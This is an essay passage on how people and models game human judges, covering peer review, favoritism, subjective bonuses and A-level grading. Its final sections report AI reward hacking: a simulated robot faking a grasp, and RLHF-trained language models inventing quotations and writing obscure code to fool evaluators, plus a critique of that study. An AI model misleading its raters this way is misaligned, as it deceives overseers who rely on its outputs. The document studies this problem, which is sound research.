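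For each university in each field, Traag and Waltman compared the share of papers that reviewers had given the top grade with the share that were among the 10 percent most cited in their area. The correlation was above 0.8 in physics, economics, clinical medicine, chemistry and public health. In physics, using citations instead of reviewers would typically change a university's share of top-graded papers by about 3 percentage points. The average share across all fields was about 30 percent.

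Aggregation can also make agreement look better than it is. If researchers compare each university's total number of top papers rather than its share, large universities come out ahead on both measures because of their size. In mathematics, the correlation was 0.96 for totals and only 0.39 for shares. Even in physics, the change would have been noticeable at some universities, and Oxford would have had 22 percent fewer top-graded papers. Traag and Waltman also had to assume how much a second panel of British reviewers would have differed from the first, since nobody had measured it.

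Italy did have such data, because its research agency sent a random sample of papers to two independent reviewers each. Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo (2020) analyzed 4,560 of these papers, from 78 universities, in *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level*. They found that metrics generally agreed with one reviewer about as well as the other reviewer did, both for single papers and for universities. Physics was the clearest exception at the university level. Two reviewers there typically differed by 1 point on a scale from 3 to 30, while a reviewer and the citation measure differed by 1.9. The authors warn that real panels often use several reviewers, who might agree with each other more than two individuals do. Two of the three authors work for the agency that runs the assessment.

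We can't tell from this whether the reviewers or the citations were closer to the truth. Both may respond to real quality, but reviewers may also be impressed by a famous journal or look up how often a paper has been cited, which would explain part of the agreement. Traag and Waltman don't recommend replacing reviewers with citation counts, partly because researchers would start to pursue citations for their own sake.

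How strongly researchers respond to such formulas is also less certain than the critics suggest. Traag and colleagues note that later work has challenged the well-known finding that Australia's payments per paper led to more low-impact articles. A 2017 study found that impact improved after the payments began.

### When experience produces expertise

The case for expert judgment is stronger than these results might suggest. Daniel Kahneman, known for research on errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein, from a school that studied how skilled professionals make decisions at work, tried to settle their differences in a 2009 article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*. They concluded that people can trust an expert's intuition if two conditions hold.

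- The environment must be regular enough that the available cues really do indicate what will happen.
- The expert must have had a good chance to learn those regularities, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

They count medicine and firefighting as fairly regular environments. The future price of a single stock and political events many years away are close to unpredictable, so no amount of experience will produce a skilled intuition about them. A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses plenty of hands, but the best moves improve the odds reliably enough for the player to learn them.

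The two conditions depend on each other. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. The conditions also help explain why experts did so badly against formulas. Collins observes in *Expertise* that most fields where simple formulas did better lacked one of the two. Admissions officers typically never find out how their choices turned out, and judges get no rapid feedback on their parole decisions.

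The conditions apply to particular tasks more than to whole professions. A teacher explaining subtraction can see within minutes whether a pupil has understood, and sees this hundreds of times a year, so there is good reason to trust the teacher's sense that a child is lost. But the teacher gets almost no feedback on which lessons will still be useful to the child in ten years. Doctors' judgment also varies by task. Medicine is fairly regular as a whole, but the overall ratings of Hodgkin's patients predicted nothing.

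Peer reviewers get worse feedback. They may learn what the other reviewers thought and whether the paper was accepted, but this mostly shows whether they agreed with their colleagues. If a result they approved turns out to be wrong, they may not find out for years, or ever. Reviewers who check a proof get better feedback, because a proof is either valid or not, and someone can point out a mistake the same day.

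People paid to rate a language model's outputs get a lot of practice, but they often can't find out which of two answers was better. If the developer checks their ratings against other people's, they learn to agree with those people, which is useful but isn't the same as learning to recognize a correct answer. When the output is a program, the developer could give much better feedback by running it after the rater has judged it and telling the rater whether it worked. For advice or a poem, there may be no result to report.

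### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The experiments on agreement can detect only some of a judge's mistakes. An error is random if it varies from one judge to the next, as when one reviewer is tired and another likes the topic. Averaging reduces this kind of error. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that the variance due to a single reviewer's own opinion was 1.27. Averaging the scores of three independent reviewers reduces this to about 0.42, and averaging nine reduces it to about 0.14. In their simulations, decisions also became more consistent as reviewers were added, though each extra reviewer helped less than the last.

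A shared bias is an error that most judges make in the same direction, so averaging their judgments doesn't reduce it. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, and so agree perfectly but are both wrong. The statistical model has the same problem, because *f* stands for a paper's "objective quality" but measures whatever the reviewers have in common. If they all overrate papers with difficult mathematics, that preference becomes part of *f*. For this reason Cortes and Lawrence prefer some inconsistency to a committee that always rejects the same kind of good paper.

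Raters of model outputs seem to share biases too. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but at only 0.49 with correctness. If the evaluators had shared only some ability to recognize correct programs, their verdicts should have correlated with each other at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the evaluators were equally accurate and that both correlations describe the same sort of programs. But the gap between 0.24 and 0.63 is large, which suggests that the evaluators often agreed for reasons that had little to do with correctness.

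Someone who wants to influence judges can do more with a bias the judges share than with random error. Random error mainly helps authors who keep trying. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, one accepted 14.9 percent of those the other had rejected, so an author might succeed by resubmitting a rejected paper unchanged. With a shared bias, the author can choose what to change in the paper, because the same change will impress most of the reviewers who might read it.

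Like Dawes's formulas fitted to judges, a reward model can be more consistent than the people it imitates, because training on many comparisons averages out many of their individual errors. But if most raters prefer longer answers, the reward model is likely to apply that preference more consistently than any of them did.

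## How do people game human judges?

People who know what a judge likes can game the judge's decision, just as they can game a formula they know. Governments and firms often adopted numbers and examinations because they had stopped trusting someone's discretion, and critics of metrics have to address that history.

### Numbers as an answer to distrust

The historian Theodore Porter made this case in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), arguing that officials and professionals often turned to quantification under pressure from suspicious outsiders, not because their own work required it. An official without a popular mandate is easy to accuse of bias, and a decision made by explicit rules at least looks impartial. In *Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter adds that private or tacit knowledge works best within tightly knit groups. Larger publics, who cannot know the experts personally, need explicit,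 impersonal methods.

Experts often resisted rules that limited their discretion. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) quotes Porter's account of Victorian actuaries who told a parliamentary committee that a sound insurance company depends on judgment and discretion. Muller later defended experience in a similar way. One of the actuaries, Charles Ansell, had feared that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant young mathematician who had never set a premium. The actuaries also warned that uniform rules imposed by the state might produce "uniform errors." This was a reasonable concern, since a mistake in a compulsory formula would affect every company at once, but they were also defending their own freedom from supervision.

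Porter doesn't want rules to replace discretion altogether. In Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, an interview, he says that professional discretion can temper rules.

Reformers hoped to improve Britain's civil service by taking appointments away from patrons. Before the 1850s, candidates commonly got posts through patronage. The Treasury had a patronage secretary, Sir William Hayter, and according to PoliticsHome (2024), bags of guineas changed hands. In their 1854 report, the officials Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan complained that the service attracted "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable", as Richard Willis recounts in a history of the civil service examinations. Their report helped introduce competitive testing.

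The philosopher John Stuart Mill supported the change in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wanted candidates to be examined by people who were not engaged in politics and had the same standing as university honours examiners. A minister might appoint someone incompetent because the candidate's family could deliver votes, but an examiner outside politics had no use for the votes. Mill also insisted that candidates compete for places instead of merely reaching a pass mark. The government was coming to share this view. Hansard's record of an 1856 Commons debate, *Admissions to the Civil Service*, includes a letter giving the colonial secretary's opinion that some competition would be a far more effective security than a test alone.

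Many people thought the reformers had slandered the existing staff. In the Lords in March 1854, according to Hansard, one speaker called the accusations in the reformers' report indefensible and unjust, and said its authors could not blame haste because they had taken more than five years over them. The novelist Anthony Trollope, who worked for the Post Office, rejected the charge of indolence in *The Civil Service as a Profession*. He said young men generally had the career chosen for them because they needed an early income.

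The case for examinations requires only that a candidate could get a post by being useful to a patron. It doesn't depend on the clerks being lazy, and Trollope may well have been right about his colleagues. Examinations still relied on human judgment, since somebody had to mark the papers, but they changed who judged the candidates and let those judges see only the candidates' answers.

### Influence and favoritism

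In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1988) argues that because changing jobs is costly, employees can't simply leave when a manager's decision hurts them. Their contracts usually don't compensate them for it either, so if the manager has discretion, they have a reason to spend time trying to influence the decision. Economists call this effort an influence activity. It includes lobbying and flattery, and also real work that an employee chooses mainly because the boss will notice it.

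The organization loses the time employees spend campaigning, and it may also get a worse decision. Milgrom proposes limiting managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a great deal to employees but hardly at all to the organization. Assigning offices might be an example. A firm gains little from finding the ideal person for the office with the best view, so it may as well go by seniority and avoid the campaigning.

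Milgrom and John Roberts considered a wider set of defenses in another paper. An organization can restrict access to decision-makers, change the criteria to favor those who do productive work, or use direct financial incentives. They found that an efficiently designed organization would use financial incentives only as a last resort.

A supervisor's verdict can also be wrong without any effort from the employee. In Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, the supervisor simply likes some subordinates more than others. The supervisor privately observes an employee's performance, with some error, and reports it to management. Management has its own rough information and docks the supervisor's pay if the report is too far from it. The supervisor weighs that penalty against the pleasure of helping a favorite, or of hurting someone they dislike. The resulting bias in the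 report is

*bias = ητ / λ*

where *η* is how much the supervisor likes or dislikes the employee, *τ* is how much the employee's pay depends on the report, and *λ* is how heavily management punishes apparent bias. If a firm doubles the effect of a supervisor's report on pay, it doubles the bias in the report. Prendergast and Topel cite studies in which supervisors did distort their ratings more when money depended on them. They note that this differs from ordinary measurement error, because the reward scheme itself makes the measurement worse. This is close to Campbell's law, although the indicator here is one person's opinion.

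Garicano, Palacios and Prendergast (2001), in *Favoritism Under Social Pressure*, found that Spanish football referees shortened close games when the home team was ahead and lengthened them when it was behind. This bias, which helped home teams without their players having to do anything, appeared only in close games and changed when the rewards for winning increased. It also varied with the size and composition of the crowd, which suggests that the referees wanted to satisfy the spectators.

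In the workplace model, favoritism hurts the firm in two ways. Pay depends partly on luck, so workers demand more money to bear the risk, and management assigns some people to the wrong jobs because it relies on misleading reports. Firms usually respond by giving the supervisor's opinion less weight than its accuracy deserves and relying more on something the supervisor can't alter, such as years of service. Prendergast and Topel cite a finding that only 14 percent of nonunion firms based layoffs on productivity alone, ignoring seniority. They also describe an American economics department that gave tenure to anyone with six articles in refereed journals, including one in a top-five journal, and paid little attention to what senior colleagues thought of the research. Earlier favoritism had allegedly led to rules like this. The research-assessment reformers who want to replace publication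 counts with peer judgment would therefore undo at least some rules that were meant to protect candidates from favoritism among their peers.

Such rules aren't always best in the model. Supervisors enjoy having power, so a firm can in effect sell it to them, and in some versions the firm does best by tolerating favoritism and strengthening incentives. That result assumes that the firm can charge supervisors the right price for their biases and that workers are paid more for enduring them.

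### Why a subjective bonus depends on trust

Employers can abuse subjective judgment too, as employees and biased supervisors can. An employer who has promised a bonus for good work can save money by claiming that the work was bad. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) worked out what this means for firms that want judgment to make up for a flawed metric in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*.

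Sears paid mechanics in its auto-repair shops according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorized. Mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary work, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. A supervisor who knew about cars might have recognized the unnecessary repairs, which is a reason to base pay on a supervisor's opinion instead. The drawback is that mechanics can't do much about an unfair opinion, whereas they can sue the firm over an unpaid commission.

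In the model, one firm and one worker deal with each other repeatedly. Each period, the worker chooses an effort level, *a*, which is also the probability of making a contribution worth 1 to the firm. The effort costs the worker *γa²*. Both sides can see whether the worker made the contribution, but neither can prove it to a court.

There is also an objective measure that a court can check, such as the number of items produced. The probability that it shows a success is *μa*. On average *μ* is 1, but it varies from day to day. When *μ* is high, the worker gets a good figure for little effort, and when *μ* is near zero, good work barely affects the measure. The worker knows *μ* before deciding how hard to work, but the firm doesn't.

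The firm can offer a bonus *b* for a real contribution and a bonus *β* for a good figure. If the worker trusts the firm to pay, the most profitable effort for the worker is

*a = (b + μβ) / 2γ*

The best effort for the two sides together is *1/2γ*, which the worker would choose every day if *b* were 1 and *β* were 0.

Suppose first that the firm uses only the objective measure. The worker then works too hard on days when *μ* is high and too little on days when it is low. The firm's best bonus is

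*β = 1 / (1 + v)*

where *v* is the variance of *μ*, or how distorted the measure is. A perfect measure has a variance of 0 and deserves the full bonus of 1. At a variance of 1 the firm should offer only half as much, because weak incentives do less damage than strong ones that point in the wrong direction.

With only the subjective bonus, the distortion disappears but the worker has to trust the firm. In a one-off job the firm would always deny that the contribution had happened. The worker would expect this and make no effort. In a lasting relationship, a worker who has been cheated can refuse to work for the firm again, so honesty pays as long as

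*V(b) ≥ rb*

Here *V(b)* is the firm's profit per period and *r* is its discount rate, which is high if the firm cares little about future income. In an example from Baker and colleagues, *γ* is 3 and the worker could earn 0.02 elsewhere. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the worker can trust a promise of the full bonus. At 7 percent the largest credible bonus is about 0.89, and at 10 percent no promise is credible.

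Now suppose the firm uses both subjective and objective bonuses. If it breaks its promise to pay a subjective bonus, it can no longer motivate the worker with one, but it can still offer the objective bonus. A better objective measure therefore makes breaking the promise less costly. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a firm with no objective measure could credibly promise a subjective bonus of about 0.69, but a firm whose objective measure has a variance below 12/13 can't credibly promise any.

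The measure can leave the firm worse off. With a variance of 0.5, the firm must rely on the objective bonus alone and earns about 0.036 per period. Without the measure, it would have earned about 0.056, because the worker could have trusted the firm's judgment. In the 1994 published version, Baker and colleagues note that an effective enough objective contract can rule out even subjective bonuses that would otherwise have produced the ideal result.

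A bad measure can have the opposite effect. In the example, a firm that relied only on an objective measure with a variance above 19/6 would lose money, so a firm that broke its promise could not fall back on the measure and would have to shut down. But a small bonus tied to the measure still makes the relationship more profitable while it lasts, so the firm has more to lose by cheating and the worker can trust a larger subjective bonus. At a discount rate of 9 percent, the two kinds of bonus would work together over a considerable range of distortion where neither would work alone.

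The firm can also use judgment to correct the number directly. Suppose it learns *μ* at the end of the day, as a sales manager might learn that one salesperson had inherited all the easy customers. It could then pay less for a good figure on an easy day and more on a hard one. A reward of *1/μ* would remove the distortion. Here too the worker depends on the firm's honesty, and the firm is most tempted to cheat after the hardest days, when it owes the most.

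Workers at Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, earned about half their pay from a piece rate and half from a year-end bonus that depended on a supervisor's rating of their dependability, quality, output and cooperation. The bonuses took about half of the company's profits before taxes and bonuses, so the company could have saved a lot of money by giving everyone low ratings. Its president said in 1975 that the system would not work if employees didn't trust management. Baker and colleagues offer Lincoln as a case that fits their model, but it doesn't test the model, and other things the company did well may explain why its workers were unusually productive.

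The main version of the model also assumes the supervisor's opinion is accurate. When Baker and colleagues relax this assumption, they describe that opinion, like the objective measure, as an imperfect proxy whose errors the worker knows about and can exploit. The worker can concentrate on whatever the supervisor notices and likes, whether or not it helps the firm. The only important difference left is that a court can enforce agreements based on the objective measure but not those based on the supervisor's opinion.

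One suggested remedy is to use several evaluators. A junior academic with one senior colleague to impress can study that colleague's taste in research. A committee whose members have different tastes is harder to satisfy that way, and Baker and colleagues add that keeping the members' identities secret helps. Using several evaluators works only to the extent that their biases are independent.

### A trial in Chinese local government

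*Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in China that tested something close to that suggestion. The researchers worked with two provincial governments and 3,785 recent college graduates on two-year contracts in rural townships. Most of the graduates badly wanted permanent posts, which required a satisfactory evaluation, and about 40 percent eventually got them. Influence activities included making supervisors coffee, doing their personal chores and picking up their children from school.

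Each graduate reported to two supervisors, one from the Communist Party and one from the administration. The researchers randomly chose one of the two as the evaluator, whose opinion alone would count. They told some graduates at the start of the year which supervisor it was, while the others didn't find out until the year was over. Nobody told the supervisors during the year, so the supervisors had no obvious reason to treat the graduates differently.

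VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), a summary by the researchers, describes graduates who each had two supervisors, one of whom was chosen at random to evaluate them. When graduates knew which supervisor was the evaluator, that supervisor rated them 0.22 points higher than the other did, on a seven-point scale. When they didn't know, the difference was 0.02 points. Since the choice was random, the gap most likely came from something the graduates did. Colleagues noticed it too. They weren't told who the evaluator was, but when asked which supervisor would be more positive about a graduate who knew, they picked the evaluator 57 percent of the time.

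Hiding the evaluator's identity also seems to have improved the graduates' work. Coworkers gave the graduates an average score of 5.34 when the evaluator was secret and 5.12 when the graduates knew who it was. These scores are also opinions, so graduates could have raised them by winning over their coworkers, but de Janvry and colleagues tested this explanation and rejected it. Extra pay for things such as overtime and night shifts also suggests an improvement. Graduates who didn't know their evaluator earned 2.4 percent more per month.

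The published version of the study, *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, reports that the graduates influenced evaluators partly by shifting effort to tasks that were more important and visible to the evaluator. Some graduates were therefore doing real work, and not just favors such as making coffee, in order to impress the evaluator. A supervisor would find this hard to object to or even notice.

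The 0.22 points measure only influence that graduates aimed at one supervisor and not the other. If a graduate flattered both equally, both ratings would rise and the gap between them would stay at zero. The experiment shows that secrecy discourages people from catering to one judge's personal tastes, but not how much graduates gained from things both supervisors liked.

### Students, interviewers and teachers

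Universities commonly ask students to rate their teachers. Students see far more of the teaching than any administrator does, but they rate it before they know how useful the course will be. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Scott Carrell and James West (2010) compared those ratings with how students did later. At the US Air Force Academy, more than 10,000 students had been randomly assigned to professors in required courses, whereas popular professors might otherwise have attracted better students. Everyone in a course followed the same syllabus and took the same exams, and then went on to compulsory advanced courses.

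Professors whose students did well in introductory calculus got better ratings from them, but those students tended to do worse in the advanced courses that followed. The differences between professors were small, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 of the standard deviation in students' grades. Less experienced professors tended to produce better results in the introductory course but worse results later. One possible reason is that some professors taught mainly what would be on the exam, while others taught the subject more thoroughly and made the course harder to enjoy.

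This result is a problem for anyone who wants to use judgment to check a metric, because the students' ratings agreed with the exam scores, and both tended to be lower for the professors who had taught the most lasting mathematics. The study doesn't show that professors set out to win good ratings, but a professor who wanted them would have had a reason to teach for the current term's exam.

Job interviewers have even less to go on, since they may see a candidate for only an hour. In *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2009), Murray Barrick, Jonathan Shaffer and Sandra DeGrassi combined the results of earlier studies of how candidates present themselves through appearance, impression management (such as praising the interviewer or promoting oneself), and verbal and nonverbal behavior. All of these were more closely related to interviewers' ratings than to later job performance. The effect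 on ratings was greater in unstructured interviews, where interviewers decide what to ask as they go.

A candidate who presents well may also be good with customers, so interviewers could be partly right to favor one. But studies of this kind usually measure job performance by asking a supervisor, who may be susceptible to the same charm. The connection between self-presentation and good work could then be weaker than it looks.

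The pandemic led to a much larger change in who judged students. Students in England normally take A-level exams at about 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. In 2020 the government cancelled the exams, and schools submitted the grades they thought their students would have achieved. Ofqual, the exams regulator, adjusted these with a statistical model, but after protests the government let students keep the school's grade if it was higher. In 2021 teachers awarded the grades, using evidence such as coursework and mock exams.

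| Year | Main basis for grades | A-level entries graded A or A*, UK |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Examinations | 25.4% |
| 2020 | Schools' estimates | 38.5% |
| 2021 | Teachers' assessments | 44.8% |
| 2022 | Examinations, with lenient grading | 36.4% |
| 2023 | Examinations | 27.2% |

Most of the rise in grades could have happened with honest teachers, though teachers did have reasons to inflate grades. They knew their students, wanted them to get into university, and in some cases had to face their parents. But suppose ten students each have a 60 percent chance of an A. A teacher who predicts the most likely grade for each student will predict ten A's, while an examination would produce about six, because some students would have a bad day and the teacher can't know in advance which ones.

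Exam boards also normally set grade boundaries to keep results fairly stable from year to year. Thousands of schools grading separately had no such mechanism. In 2021 teachers assessed students only on what they had been taught, and often had several pieces of work to choose from, which may have given a fairer picture of what some students could do. The fall in grades after 2021 doesn't settle the question either, because Ofqual deliberately brought them down in two steps. Since the government had suspended school league tables, schools also had less to gain from inflated grades than in an ordinary year.

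### When pleasing the judge is cheaper than doing the work

People are tempted to game a judge when winning approval takes less effort than doing the work. This depends partly on what the judge can see. An interviewer can't watch the candidate do the job, so a good anecdote about a past project may count for as much as the project. Calculus students rating their teacher can't yet see how well the class prepared them for next year's course. Even an impartial judge might reward the wrong thing in these cases.

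Better information doesn't help if the judge has a reason to be kind. The A-level teachers probably knew the people they judged better than any other judges in these studies did. An examiner who marks anonymous scripts knows almost nothing about the students, but doesn't have to worry about disappointing them. Patrons in the old civil service may also have known their candidates well, but they sometimes had good reasons to appoint the wrong ones. Keeping judges apart from the people they judge, as Milgrom and Roberts suggest, therefore sacrifices local knowledge, as Campbell noticed with outside evaluators.

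A less disruptive precaution worked in the Chinese trial, where both supervisors kept all their contact with the graduates and only the evaluator's name was secret. It worked best when the two supervisors wanted similar things from the graduates' work. The graduates could then satisfy both by doing the job well, while a personal favor to one supervisor had only an even chance of going to the evaluator. But secrecy does not protect against a preference that most judges share, such as liking to be agreed with, a problem that developers of language models have also had to deal with.

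## Do models trained on human ratings learn to mislead the raters?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a training method that OpenAI developed with DeepMind. A person watches two short video clips of a machine's behavior and picks the one closer to the goal, and an algorithm works out a reward that fits these choices. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to fool the people training it by putting its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

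Unlike the simplest version of RLHF, this method kept collecting human judgments of new clips as the behavior changed, so the evaluators could in principle have rejected the trick as soon as it appeared. But they couldn't tell from a flat picture how far the hand was from the object. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators estimate depth.

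The same method taught a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. Human judgment had an advantage over a formula here because a backflip is hard to define but easy to recognize. With the grasp, the evaluators couldn't see whether the robot was holding the object. Faults in a long written answer can be even harder to find, since a reader may have to check every claim.

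### Testing evaluators before and after training

Wen and colleagues studied whether language models learn to mislead people during ordinary RLHF. In most earlier experiments, researchers had produced this behavior on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or by using a reward designed to be easy to hack. Wen and colleagues said they used only standard methods, and they called the result "unintended sophistry". The main dispute later was over whether their methods really were standard.

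In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. One option was the correct answer, which three to five people had determined without a time limit, and the other was the wrong answer that had attracted the most votes.

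The programming task used problems from another collection, APPS. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

Wen and colleagues trained two models on the reading task, each against a different reward model. One reward model was task-specific and had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions in an earlier study of AI debate. The other was general and had learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two models' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple.

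They then hired people to judge the outputs. For the reading task, they recruited 45 evaluators on Upwork, a freelancing website, and kept 35 after dropping those who did badly in a training round, particularly anyone who simply agreed with the model. Most of the 35 described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs, and could write and run their own tests.

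Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each programming question. Their pay depended on accuracy, with a correct verdict on a reading question earning $3 and a wrong one $1.50. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and no one judged the same question twice.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
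|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly improved. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they rose because its wrong answers became more convincing, not because the questions were harder.

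The reading evaluators were not very accurate to begin with. They had three minutes for a passage that would take about fifteen to read at an ordinary speed, so they must have skimmed. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, their error rate was worse than a coin toss, even though they had the passage in front of them. This comparison is rough because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as disagreeing with the model.

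Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes when judging the model's output after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced this result. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming, which had only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049. Evaluators did not put in less effort after RLHF either. They used the full three minutes for reading comprehension questions in both conditions. On programs written after RLHF, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

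### How the wrong answers convinced people

Both reading models invented evidence, but RLHF made the inventions more convincing. Before RLHF, fabricated quotations were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. In one case after RLHF, the model was asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. It wrongly answered that this would bring publishers more money, and supported its answer with made-up quotations full of figures on the gains to the British and Australian economies. An evaluator agreed, saying that the statement and statistics showed the answer was correct.

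After RLHF, the model also defended one answer consistently, whereas before it might start by defending one and end by defending the other, which evaluators noticed at once. Its errors about cause and effect became subtler. It could also quote real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so an evaluator who looked up the quotation would find it.

After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, and the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of them. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3 percent of the official tests but failed the first test an evaluator tried. The one written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8 percent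 of the official tests.

Evaluators also used a shortcut, often looking first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, such as a reference to an item beyond the end of a list. The trained model was less likely to write such code. This would improve a program that otherwise worked, but it removed the clue evaluators had used to spot bad ones.

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the true reward, rewarding the model only for choosing the right answer or passing every test. Correctness rose this time, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the model had no incentive to improve its explanations, and the evaluators were often unconvinced and chose "not sure". The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed reward, so the flawed reward seems to have caused most of the misleading.

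Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the problem without human readers. Earlier researchers had built a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect flawed programs from a model they had trained to sabotage code when a trigger appeared. The probe worked almost perfectly on that model but did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. A developer who spot-checks a few outputs instead can be misled in the same ways as the evaluators.

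### What the reward model never saw

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique of the experiment, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which later appeared among the 2026 blog posts of ICLR, the conference that had published the original paper. They had set out to extend the work and began by rerunning the reading experiment with the original code. They reproduced its simulated part, in which the reward rises during training while accuracy falls slightly.

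They then noticed that their trained models chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B to 88.5 percent of questions. A model that answered from the passages should have spread its choices more evenly.

Chandna and colleagues found a likely explanation in the code. During training, the software cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and in 86 to 88 percent of cases it judged that they did not. This relies on one model's judgment, but GPT-4o answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly when given the full story, so it was probably a reliable check. For most questions, the policy could only guess and make the guess sound good.

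The reward model had even less information, because it never saw the story. It received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it couldn't tell an accurate quotation from an invented one, but it could still reward arguments that sounded right. The policy was trained on those rewards, and for the most part it hadn't seen the story either.

Chandna and colleagues changed the setup to see what difference this made. They gave both models the full story, which required a newer model that could take in longer texts, Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2. They also told the policy to reason before answering, whereas the original had answered first and justified itself afterwards, and they gave the reward model instructions to distrust quotations that did not match the story. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward rose with it. In the original experiment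 accuracy had gone from about 52 to 50 percent, no better than chance. (A training curve in the critique's appendix goes from 36 to 70 percent, which differs at the start but leads to much the same place.)

This reversal is striking, but they had changed several things at once. To separate the effects, they kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened stories, without giving the reward model the story. Accuracy fell to around chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. The reward hacking did not come back, so the newer model or the new instructions had removed it, but they didn't test which.

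They write in their summary that the hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text. The last test doesn't support a claim that strong, because the text was missing in that test and they saw no hacking. They also counted reward hacking only when accuracy fell while the reward rose. Under a broader definition, a model that earned more reward while its accuracy stayed at chance would be hacking too.

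The critique has other limits. Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in only one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often the 35 evaluators would have accepted the corrected model's wrong answers. They explain that each run took about three days on eight expensive processors and their academic budget was tight.

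They looked at the programming task more briefly. Training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, which was one of the things that had misled the evaluators. But they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect on that task.

### What the original team replied

Before publishing, Chandna and colleagues contacted the original team, who replied that the reward model's flaws were intentional. They said a reward model without the article was meant to simulate people who don't have time to check each answer against a long article. The first author added that the human judges in the earlier debate study, whose verdicts were used to train the task-specific reward model, hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other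 help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

The original team defended using shortened stories by saying that popular training software commonly cuts texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones even if the leading laboratories can. They also defended calling the deception of people "unintended", because they had not told the model to deceive or directly rewarded deception, and they thought the flawed reward model differed enough from real evaluators to justify the word. They conceded that intention is a matter of degree and that others might draw the line elsewhere.

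This defense is reasonable for a study of what happens under bad supervision. It fits the published paper less well, because the paper describes the setup as a standard pipeline and doesn't mention that the reward model lacked the story. A reader would assume that the reward model had received the text the questions were about. The missing story also matters for the conclusion, because a developer who noticed the problem would normally fix it before worrying about sophistry.

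Both sides agree that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say that this is clearly true in theory and that misleading behavior has also appeared in real products, though those products had learned from users' reactions, which need a separate discussion. They doubt that the experiment shows how often such behavior arises when developers train on paid annotators' ratings, and they think its effects are probably much larger than they would be in a sound pipeline.

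### How much of the finding survives

The human verdicts still hold, because the evaluators had the passage and accepted more wrong answers after training. So a model that had learned to satisfy a reward model without access to the passage could also satisfy people who had it but only three minutes to look at it. The tricks could have turned out to work only on the reward model, like the barely readable summaries that scored well on ROUGE.

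The experiment doesn't show that RLHF normally does this. With the full story available, the policy could earn approval more easily by finding the right answer. People tend to game a judge when winning approval is easier than doing good work, and the same seems to be true of the policy. In the original setup, good work was nearly impossible on most questions, so the policy could only pursue approval.

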